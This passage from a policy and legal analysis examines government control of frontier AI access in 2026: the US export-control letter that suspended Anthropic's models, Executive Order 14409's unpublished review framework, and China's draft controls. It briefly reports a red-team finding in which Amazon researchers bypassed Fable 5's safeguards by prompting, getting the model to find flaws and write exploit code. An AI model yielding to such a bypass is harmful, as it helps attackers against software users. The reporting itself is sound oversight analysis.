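Defenders of these laws can reply that disclosure affects access indirectly, because a company that has to explain why a release is safe will think harder about who gets access. If the company presents vetting users as a safeguard, the AI Office can ask how the vetting works. In California, a company that puts access rules in its published framework and then ignores them risks a fine. Journalists, customers and rivals also read the public reports and may notice a badly chosen partner.

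This is a good argument about the mistake of admitting a dangerous or careless user, who adds to the risk that the developer has to assess. Turning down a competent hospital supplier does not add to that risk, because the laws cover harm that a model might cause, and the harm to patients comes from flaws that already existed. A model that only its developer can use will look safer in a risk report than one that 200 organisations share. A cautious developer may therefore respond to these duties by admitting fewer organisations.

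The dates do not show that disclosure law caused developers to publish their access criteria. Anthropic published detailed criteria in October, two months after the EU's powers began, but OpenAI had already listed its own factors in June. Customers and excluded organisations were also pressing both companies for access.

EU law leaves room for a more ambitious argument that the Commission could treat early access for defenders as a safety measure. Such access can reduce the risk from a model that is good at hacking, and the code's examples of safety measures include offering tools that others can use to reduce a model's risks. If the Commission tested such a model and found a serious threat to European hospitals, it could ask the developer to give early access to companies that maintain hospital software. The developer might also offer this itself, and Article 93 would let the Commission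 make the offer binding. A developer could object that choosing its customers is not a safety measure, and a court might agree. Even a successful order would probably name a type of organisation and leave the developer to judge which applicants qualify.

Illinois's audits could put more pressure on developers from 2028, since outside auditors will regularly check what they do. But auditors need a standard to check against. If a developer's published framework included rules for admitting users, an auditor could check a sample of rejected applications to see whether staff had followed the rules. The state laws address catastrophic risk and don't require such rules, so a developer can keep its refusals out of the audit by leaving admission rules out of its framework.

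## Export controls used to switch off access to a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to stop a release, a power that none of the three state laws gives a regulator. The department told Anthropic that foreign nationals could not use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, and that evening Anthropic switched both models off for every user. The order stayed in force for 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

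### From Amazon's report to the return of Fable 5

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to US officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then spoke by phone to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

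Accounts of the next few hours differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) does not mention such a request. In it, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it.

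Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Americans could in principle have kept using both, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

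Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic found that three other models, one of them a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these findings are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong stake in the result, though more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

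Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted Mythos 5 for named "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, which had far more users. On 30 June Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models, and access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

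Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed.

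Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing.

Not all Glasswing partners regained access to Mythos 5 when the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the remaining domestic and international members. The Atlantic Council describes the model as confined to approved US organisations after the controls ended. The restriction now depended on a privately negotiated understanding between Anthropic and the administration instead of a licence requirement, so a partner in Germany had no published document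 to consult about why it lacked access.

### A private letter with immediate effect

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export-control system. It normally extends the controls by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. BIS can instead send one company an is-informed letter, telling it in confidence that it needs a licence for a stated item. The requirement takes effect at once. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Outsiders could not read the letter to Anthropic until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review.

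Anthropic could in theory have applied for a licence to serve its foreign users, but it had to stop serving them in the meantime. A wilful breach of the export-control statute can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Few companies would risk those penalties by keeping a service running to test whether an order was valid.

BIS needs less agreement from other departments to send an is-informed letter than to decide on a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on these letters. He confirmed that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The three departments therefore had no formal say in the order that cut off all such customers, though they could have reviewed a licence application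 from Anthropic to serve a single customer in Canada.

The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in an article on Mondaq. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and it lists informing a person of a licence requirement as one way to do so, which matches the form of the letter. But the section covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment, and it is unclear whether any such process had identified models like Fable 5.

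The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It allows BIS to require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis. But the letter covered every foreign person in every country, whatever they wanted the model for, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

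### Whether an answer to a prompt is an export

Both grounds depend on an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Most exports cross a border, but a deemed export takes place entirely inside the United States. If an engineering firm in Ohio shows controlled technical drawings to a French employee, the regulations treat this as an export to France. Under this rule, the letter could apply to foreign nationals in the United States. The rule covers only releases of "technology" or source code, so Commerce would have to show that someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives one or the other.

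Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control. The table sets out how far each would support the order.

| Possible target | Argument for control | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Whoever holds them can run the model, so they are clearly technology | They stay on Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users never receive them |
| Particular answers | "Technology" includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might cover help with a cyberattack | Most answers contain nothing of the kind, and the letter did not identify the controlled items |
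| Any use of the running model | A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions | The user never sees the weights, the source code or the design |

A control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. A control on dangerous answers might justify a complete ban if Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible for this reason, but this reasoning makes the order depend on how good the filters were, which Anthropic and the government disputed.

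The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical that remote use of a model counts as a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that neither is potential access to technology. Commerce could reply that remote use is equivalent to a release because it allows "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay answers with an analogy from ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work back from object code to source code with a lot of effort.

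BIS had also interpreted its export rules more narrowly on remote access for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules as long as the provider transferred no technology or source code. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website after the June letter. An advisory opinion has less force than a regulation, and BIS may change its position. But BIS had told the whole industry through these opinions that a service like Fable 5 needed no export licence, and it departed from them in a confidential letter to one company.

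In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the weights of advanced closed models to the export control list. The Trump administration does not enforce that rule, as the analyst Chris McGuire observed on ChinaTalk. Commerce was therefore leaving the rule on weights unenforced in June 2026, when it was requiring a licence for conversations with a model.

Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

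### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

Congress has been considering the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would settle the question by adding remote access to what Commerce can control under the 2018 Act. The bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, if Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This wording seems to include a Canadian in Ohio who uses a server in Virginia, so Commerce would no longer need the deemed-export rule for such a user.

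The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, five months before the Anthropic letter. Its supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The firm described the bill as a change to existing law, since BIS did not then treat cloud computing services as exports.

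Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that the House thought Commerce lacked this power. That is good but not conclusive evidence of how people understood the law in January. Legislators sometimes write down a power an agency arguably already has, and a bill that has passed one chamber does not change what the 2018 Act means. The bill had still passed only the House in late November, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

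### Court review and the Legion LegalTech case

People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or badly explained. The 2018 Act exempts Commerce's export-control functions from the procedure act's public-comment requirements and judicial-review provisions. Commerce therefore did not have to consult the public before it sent the letter, and a judge could not cancel the letter merely because it was badly explained.

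A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang challenged its place on Commerce's trade blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that Commerce broke a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. Under that standard, a judge might think Commerce misread "release" in June and still leave the order in place.

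Legion LegalTech, a US legal-technology company that had built its product on Fable 5 and employed programmers in Canada, sued the federal government in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the 2018 Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes a passage of the complaint in which Legion blames only the government, on the grounds that Anthropic had acted "under threat of enforcement consequences".

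The case ended without a ruling. Legion dropped it once access to the models had returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice of 31 July from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". The legal doubts about Commerce's letter therefore remain unresolved, and the department can send a similar one. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court rules on it.

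Anthropic was better placed to sue than any customer because the letter was addressed to it, but it chose to comply and negotiate. This was probably the quickest way to restore access to its models, and the company was already in court with the same administration over the Pentagon's March decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A developer that depends on officials for its next release has good reasons not to challenge their authority, even when its legal arguments are strong.

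### Urgency and the missing rule

The government's best argument is that Commerce could not have published a draft rule and waited for comments while the model stayed online. Officials had a report from a credible company that the safeguards on a widely available model had failed, and they feared that foreign attackers would find the same method. Sacks described the result as a working cyber weapon. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed senior White House official described the order to Politico as "a last resort" that came only after officials had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official gave Axios a similar account.

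Kessler told Congress that the letter followed the government's own evaluation of the risks, and denied that it was a reaction to one telephone call. Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, which is also part of Commerce. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if CAISI reached that view only after the order. The government has published no evaluation from June that would let outsiders check.

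Even if the danger was as serious as officials believed, the order was an odd response. It applied to foreign nationals, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass. It also applied to Mythos 5, although the bypass concerned the safeguards on Fable 5 and only approved partners had Mythos 5. Those partners were using it to repair software, so the order took a defensive tool away from them for two weeks or more. The government could answer that it was mainly concerned about foreign intelligence services and that a mistake with the stronger model would have been worse. That might justify limits on certain countries or users, which section 744.22 already allows, but it is a weak reason to cut off a hospital supplier in Canada.

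William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to develop or choose alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. He is equally critical of loose controls, which let dangerous technology reach adversaries, and he does not expect technical fixes to last.

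The lack of a published rule also made it hard to tell whether Commerce was treating Anthropic fairly. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to Steptoe, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the same administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national-security caution. CEPA adds that the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. A published threshold would also have helped an honest official answer the suspicion that the order was motivated by a grudge.

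Commerce had a more public tool available in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list for items that BIS wants to restrict before it has worked out a permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could use the category to publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would know which models were covered. Kessler told the committee that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review set up by the president's June executive order. The June letter therefore still puts pressure on developers that have never received such a letter.

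### China's draft controls

China approached the same problem from nearly the opposite direction. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, such as its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of these conditions:

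- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure as in California's law;
- it has at least two trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights);
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four had reached the second.

Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a provider that owns the servers could qualify for automatic licensing, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Foreign customers would not need a licence to use the model through a website, app or programming interface. The draft therefore would not restrict the kind of access that Commerce cut off in June. It focuses on the files and know-how that would let others run or rebuild the model.

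ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property, which explains the exemption, since a customer who only asks questions learns little about how a model works. The ministry also gave security reasons, saying that technologies that let AI write malicious code by itself could be used against critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The exemption fits this aim less well, because a foreign attacker can get help from a model on a Chinese server without a copy of the weights. Washington was worried about this same danger.

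China's procedure was more open than the American one in some respects. The ministry published its thresholds and gave the public a month to comment, while Anthropic learned of its obligations in a letter on the day they began. But the draft does not specify whose rankings would count, and rankings often differ. Companies also had to register exports of all 40 technologies from the day of the announcement, before anyone had commented. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that had required this.

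The draft matters to organisations that a US developer has refused, since many of them will turn to Chinese open-weight models. Technology that is already public is exempt, and the ministry has promised automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development. If it keeps that promise, the company that maintains hospital software should still be able to download the next large model, though it would then depend on Chinese officials as well as US developers.

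### The five tests applied to the June order

The order affected Anthropic and its customers in different ways, so the table applies the tests to each. The foreign customer could be the hospital maintainer, which would have had Fable 5 for three days before losing access.

| Test | Anthropic | A foreign customer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce cited a statute and a regulation, but it is doubtful that they cover remote access | The same doubt applies |
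| Published criteria | None on how serious a bypass must be | None |
| Reasons | The letter named legal grounds without details of the threat; officials gave some evidence verbally | Only what Anthropic and the press made public |
| A chance to be heard | Calls on the day, then more than two weeks of talks | None |
| Independent review | Possible only on narrow grounds, and Anthropic did not seek it | Equally narrow; Legion, a US customer with staff abroad, sued but got no ruling |

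Anthropic did better than its customers on the fourth test because it could offer to build a new classifier, lend staff and give early access to its next models. The maintainer could offer nothing that Commerce wanted. Anthropic and Commerce decided between themselves when the maintainer would get the model back, and neither had a duty to consider the maintainer's hospitals.

The Remote Access Security Act would improve only the first row. It would require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, in secret where necessary, but not to get their approval. Because an is-informed letter is not a regulation, Commerce might not have to tell the committees about one.

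## The US voluntary review and the government's list of trusted partners

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. The order disclaims any power to license them. Over the following months, officials asked OpenAI to limit a release, told developers which customers the government had cleared for early access, and refused to publish the rules of the review. Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that developers wait for government approval even though no law requires it.

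### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites the president's authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States, without naming a statute that gives the government power over AI models. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but a president needs separate legal authority to impose duties on private companies.

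The table sets out the clauses that bear on access to models.

| Section | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2(c)(iii) | The Department of Homeland Security must issue directives and guidance that help agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate" | When access is appropriate, and who pays for it |
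| 3(a) | Agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold for a covered frontier model; the director of the NSA decides which models meet it | Where the threshold lies, and how a developer could contest a designation |
| 3(b)(i) | A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered | How long officials may take to answer |
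| 3(b)(ii) | A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners" | What officials do if they find a problem, and whether their access then ends |
| 3(b)(iii) | The developer and the government "collaborate" to select trusted partners for early access | Who qualifies, who decides if they disagree, and how long early access lasts |
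| 3(c) | Nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement | Whether officials may use other laws against a developer that declines |
| 5(c) | The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government | Nothing |

The benchmark covers only hacking and related skills, so a model that was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not become a covered frontier model for that reason.

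The clause counts the 30 days back from the day the developer gives the model to its first trusted partners, although many press accounts described the period as a review before public release. The clause sets no date by which the public must get the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* observes that a covered model could therefore stay with the government and a few selected companies indefinitely. It adds that officials first planned a 90-day period and cut it to 30 to win over sceptical companies.

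Section 3(c) is also narrower than it looks, because it limits only how officials may read section 3. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce considers its export controls to be such a power. The June letter to Anthropic went against the voluntary spirit of the order but did not breach its text.

The clause most useful to defenders, in section 2, names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that officials should help. Neither Anthropic's selection criteria nor any of the frontier-developer laws had done this. But the clause concerns operators in the United States, so a foreign company that maintains hospital software does not benefit from it. Under section 5(c), even an American hospital could not sue under the order.

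Choosing the NSA gave an intelligence agency the lead in judging commercial products, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A civilian body, CAISI, had been doing similar work and publishing some of its results. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that a week after the order, officials including national cyber director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally.

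### GPT-5.6 and the cleared customers

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said it did at the government's request. It had told the government which partners were taking part. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI also said it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

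Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved OpenAI's general release, which followed on 9 July. The delay lasted 13 days, less than half the period in the order. OpenAI complied with the review before the framework for it had been written. Agencies had until 1 August to finish both the framework and the threshold for covered models.

On 17 July CNBC reported that the White House had begun choosing the recipients. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report as saying that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval for their partner lists. Other summaries were more cautious. According to Quartz (2026), one source told CNBC that a new programme called GOLD EAGLE would create a central government body to decide which partners got new models. The White House had announced GOLD EAGLE on 14 July as the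 clearinghouse required by section 2(d) of the order. That section gives it the job of coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but no role in choosing who may use a model.

A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects releases. The official said that all cooperation was voluntary and that the companies still decided when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the CNBC report.

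The best evidence on this dispute is a list that the government produced in October in a lawsuit over its records. It covers 28 messages to AI developers, dated from 25 June to 17 September, which the government described as identifying trusted partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before release. The earliest is dated the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. Officials therefore did approve recipients by name. According to the list, the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which suggests that developers proposed customers and officials approved them. The list does not show how often officials rejected a name, so the companies may still have made most of the choices.

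This procedure creates a second requirement for the maintainer of hospital software. If officials work from developers' customer lists, the maintainer must first persuade a developer to put it forward, then get clearance from an office to which it has not applied. If it never got access, it might not know whether the developer or the office had turned it down.

The US review now also affects foreign governments' access. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AISI, an early tester of Mythos Preview, until US agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report carried in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

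AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of US organisations. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reported that Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy has not denied it access to every model. The executive order does not mention foreign governments or make the US government's 30 days exclusive.

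### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework on time, at the end of July, and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Officials told them that only participating companies would see the text. The order does not require publication, as Axios noted in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

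A few details of the framework have leaked, including a planned exemption for lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry did not know the framework's thresholds, which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Some people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that trusted-partner status might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although companies were unsure how the programme worked.

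Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that secret rules block the usual checks on officials, because Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen and courts can't review an action they can't identify. It also cites a White House official who reportedly told journalists on 3 August that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would publicise it.

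The first batch of records, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was 132 pages long. Screenshots in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show that officials had blacked out nearly all of it. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents identifying the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE.

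On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that accompanied the refusal.

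| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers that identify cleared partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

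The national security ground normally applies only to classified information, but an official reportedly treated the framework as unclassified in August. The administration may have classified it later, or a few passages may deal with the classified benchmark. In the second case, national security alone would not justify withholding all seven pages, though the other grounds might.

The government cited the draft order in answer to the request about legal authority. That draft is secret, and the final order that followed it names no statute, so the public still has no official explanation of what law, if any, supports clearing partners. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

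There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion column, argues that nobody yet has a settled way to certify a model as safe. On this view, the review mainly gives the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. Officials could also argue that a list of companies with access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone trying to steal the model.

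These arguments justify hiding the benchmark and perhaps some names, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the criteria for becoming a trusted partner or the legal basis for choosing one. Protect Democracy had said it did not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Secrecy about names is also a choice, since Anthropic named eleven of its Glasswing partners in April.

### Whether the review amounts to licensing

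Commentators on both the left and the right have described the arrangement as licensing. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the framework "'voluntary' in name only". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published the post *What Should Be Done* (2026), which argued that events had confirmed its author's earlier warning about the order.

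Their main evidence is the order of events. Commerce acted against Anthropic ten days after the president signed a voluntary scheme, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted a request it clearly disliked. The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. No document proves this motive, but a company preparing a major release had strong reason to consider the shutdown, which was still under way and would last 18 days in total.

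The administration had also punished Anthropic before. In March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the terms for military use of its models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described this as effectively blacklisting the company. Such a label threatens a developer's government business even if nobody interferes with its releases. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the administration acted against Anthropic.

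The designation is weaker evidence of government leverage over releases than the export order is, because the dispute was about a military contract, not the public sale of a model. By late April, the White House was also drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's newest models. The government needed Mythos, which gave Anthropic some leverage too.

However, no law requires a developer to submit a model, wait 30 days or accept the government's choice of partners, and the order expressly disclaims any such requirement. The White House maintains that the companies decide. OpenAI announced its own preview and publicly criticised the process. A company may also have good reasons to cooperate without any threat. Government testers might find flaws that its own staff had missed, and a release that officials had examined first would be easier to defend.

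The Center for American Progress also overstates two points. It calls the June export order a "stark contradiction" of the executive order, but section 5(a) left Commerce's powers intact. It also says the reported green light for GPT-5.6 formalised government approval of releases, but the clearance described in the news report was informal, and that informality is a large part of the critics' complaint. The Center's examples of abuse, such as officials giving one political party early access before an election, are hypothetical.

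The most important question is what would happen to a developer that refused. Anthropic's case in June comes closest to an answer, but David Sacks and Anthropic gave different accounts of whether the company had refused to withdraw Fable 5. No developer is publicly known to have released a covered model over the government's objection, so an outsider can't easily tell whether developers cooperate willingly or out of fear.

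By the definition used here, the GPT-5.6 preview was de facto licensing, because OpenAI had a finished model, wanted to sell it and waited until officials agreed. VandeHei's account of the NSA slowing some releases suggests there were other cases. It is less certain that every major release now needs approval, because the official who described a policy for "every new frontier model" was referring to sharing models with foreign partners, and the framework that might clarify this is secret.

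A formal licence, like the FDA's approval of a drug, would protect developers better than a voluntary review does. OpenAI received a request, which it could accept or decline but could hardly appeal. Just Security argues that judges would quickly have blocked a mandatory scheme with no plausible basis in statute. The administration got much of the same result by asking, without issuing a formal order that courts could review.

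### The chokepoint reading

The Just Security essay also explains why the largest developers might tolerate such an arrangement. It uses the term "chokepoint effect", from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, for a powerful state's ability to control others' access to a crucial point in an economic or information network. Early access to frontier models could become such a point, allowing whoever controls it to reward allies, punish opponents and set terms for everyone who wants access.

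The voluntary arrangement benefits the executive, which gets a say over an important industry without having to ask Congress for a law, invite public comments or defend its decisions in court.

The benefit to the leading developers is less obvious. Under section 3(b), agencies design the framework "with AI developers", and the order mentions no other group. A firm with good access to officials can therefore influence the rules in private, and government approval makes its products look safer. Smaller rivals have to guess what the rules are. The law firm A&O Shearman noticed that the order contained no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the agencies early and position themselves for designation. An article in Just Security interpreted this as advice to seek patronage.

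The essay appeared in June, before the export order and the framework, and later events fit the first half of its theory better than the second. Officials gained a say over customer lists and release dates. They also briefed the large developers on rules that others can't read, as the essay predicted. But Anthropic lost its two best models for 18 days, and OpenAI had to postpone a launch. Both companies used to choose their early customers alone and now share that choice with officials. If the framework exempts lower-cost open models, it also spares some of the competitors that a scheme designed to favor the incumbents would be expected to burden.

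On the day of the order, OpenAI published a nine-page paper on governing frontier AI, and an executive told Politico that the company wanted mandatory evaluations because no single developer should make such decisions alone. Published rules would reduce the private influence that supposedly makes the current system attractive. Just Security argues that a mandatory regime could lock in the same advantages for large firms. Whether it would depends on what the rules require. A licensing fee or a long safety report would burden a start-up relatively more than OpenAI, but a start-up can at least plan for published requirements.

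The theory is useful even if there is no conspiracy. Officials and developers may each prefer discretion for their own reasons, some of them respectable, such as speed and protecting trade secrets. A hospital supplier or foreign government outside the arrangement would still be shut out.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public document in addition to the secret one. The accord was named after the term that Trump told agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

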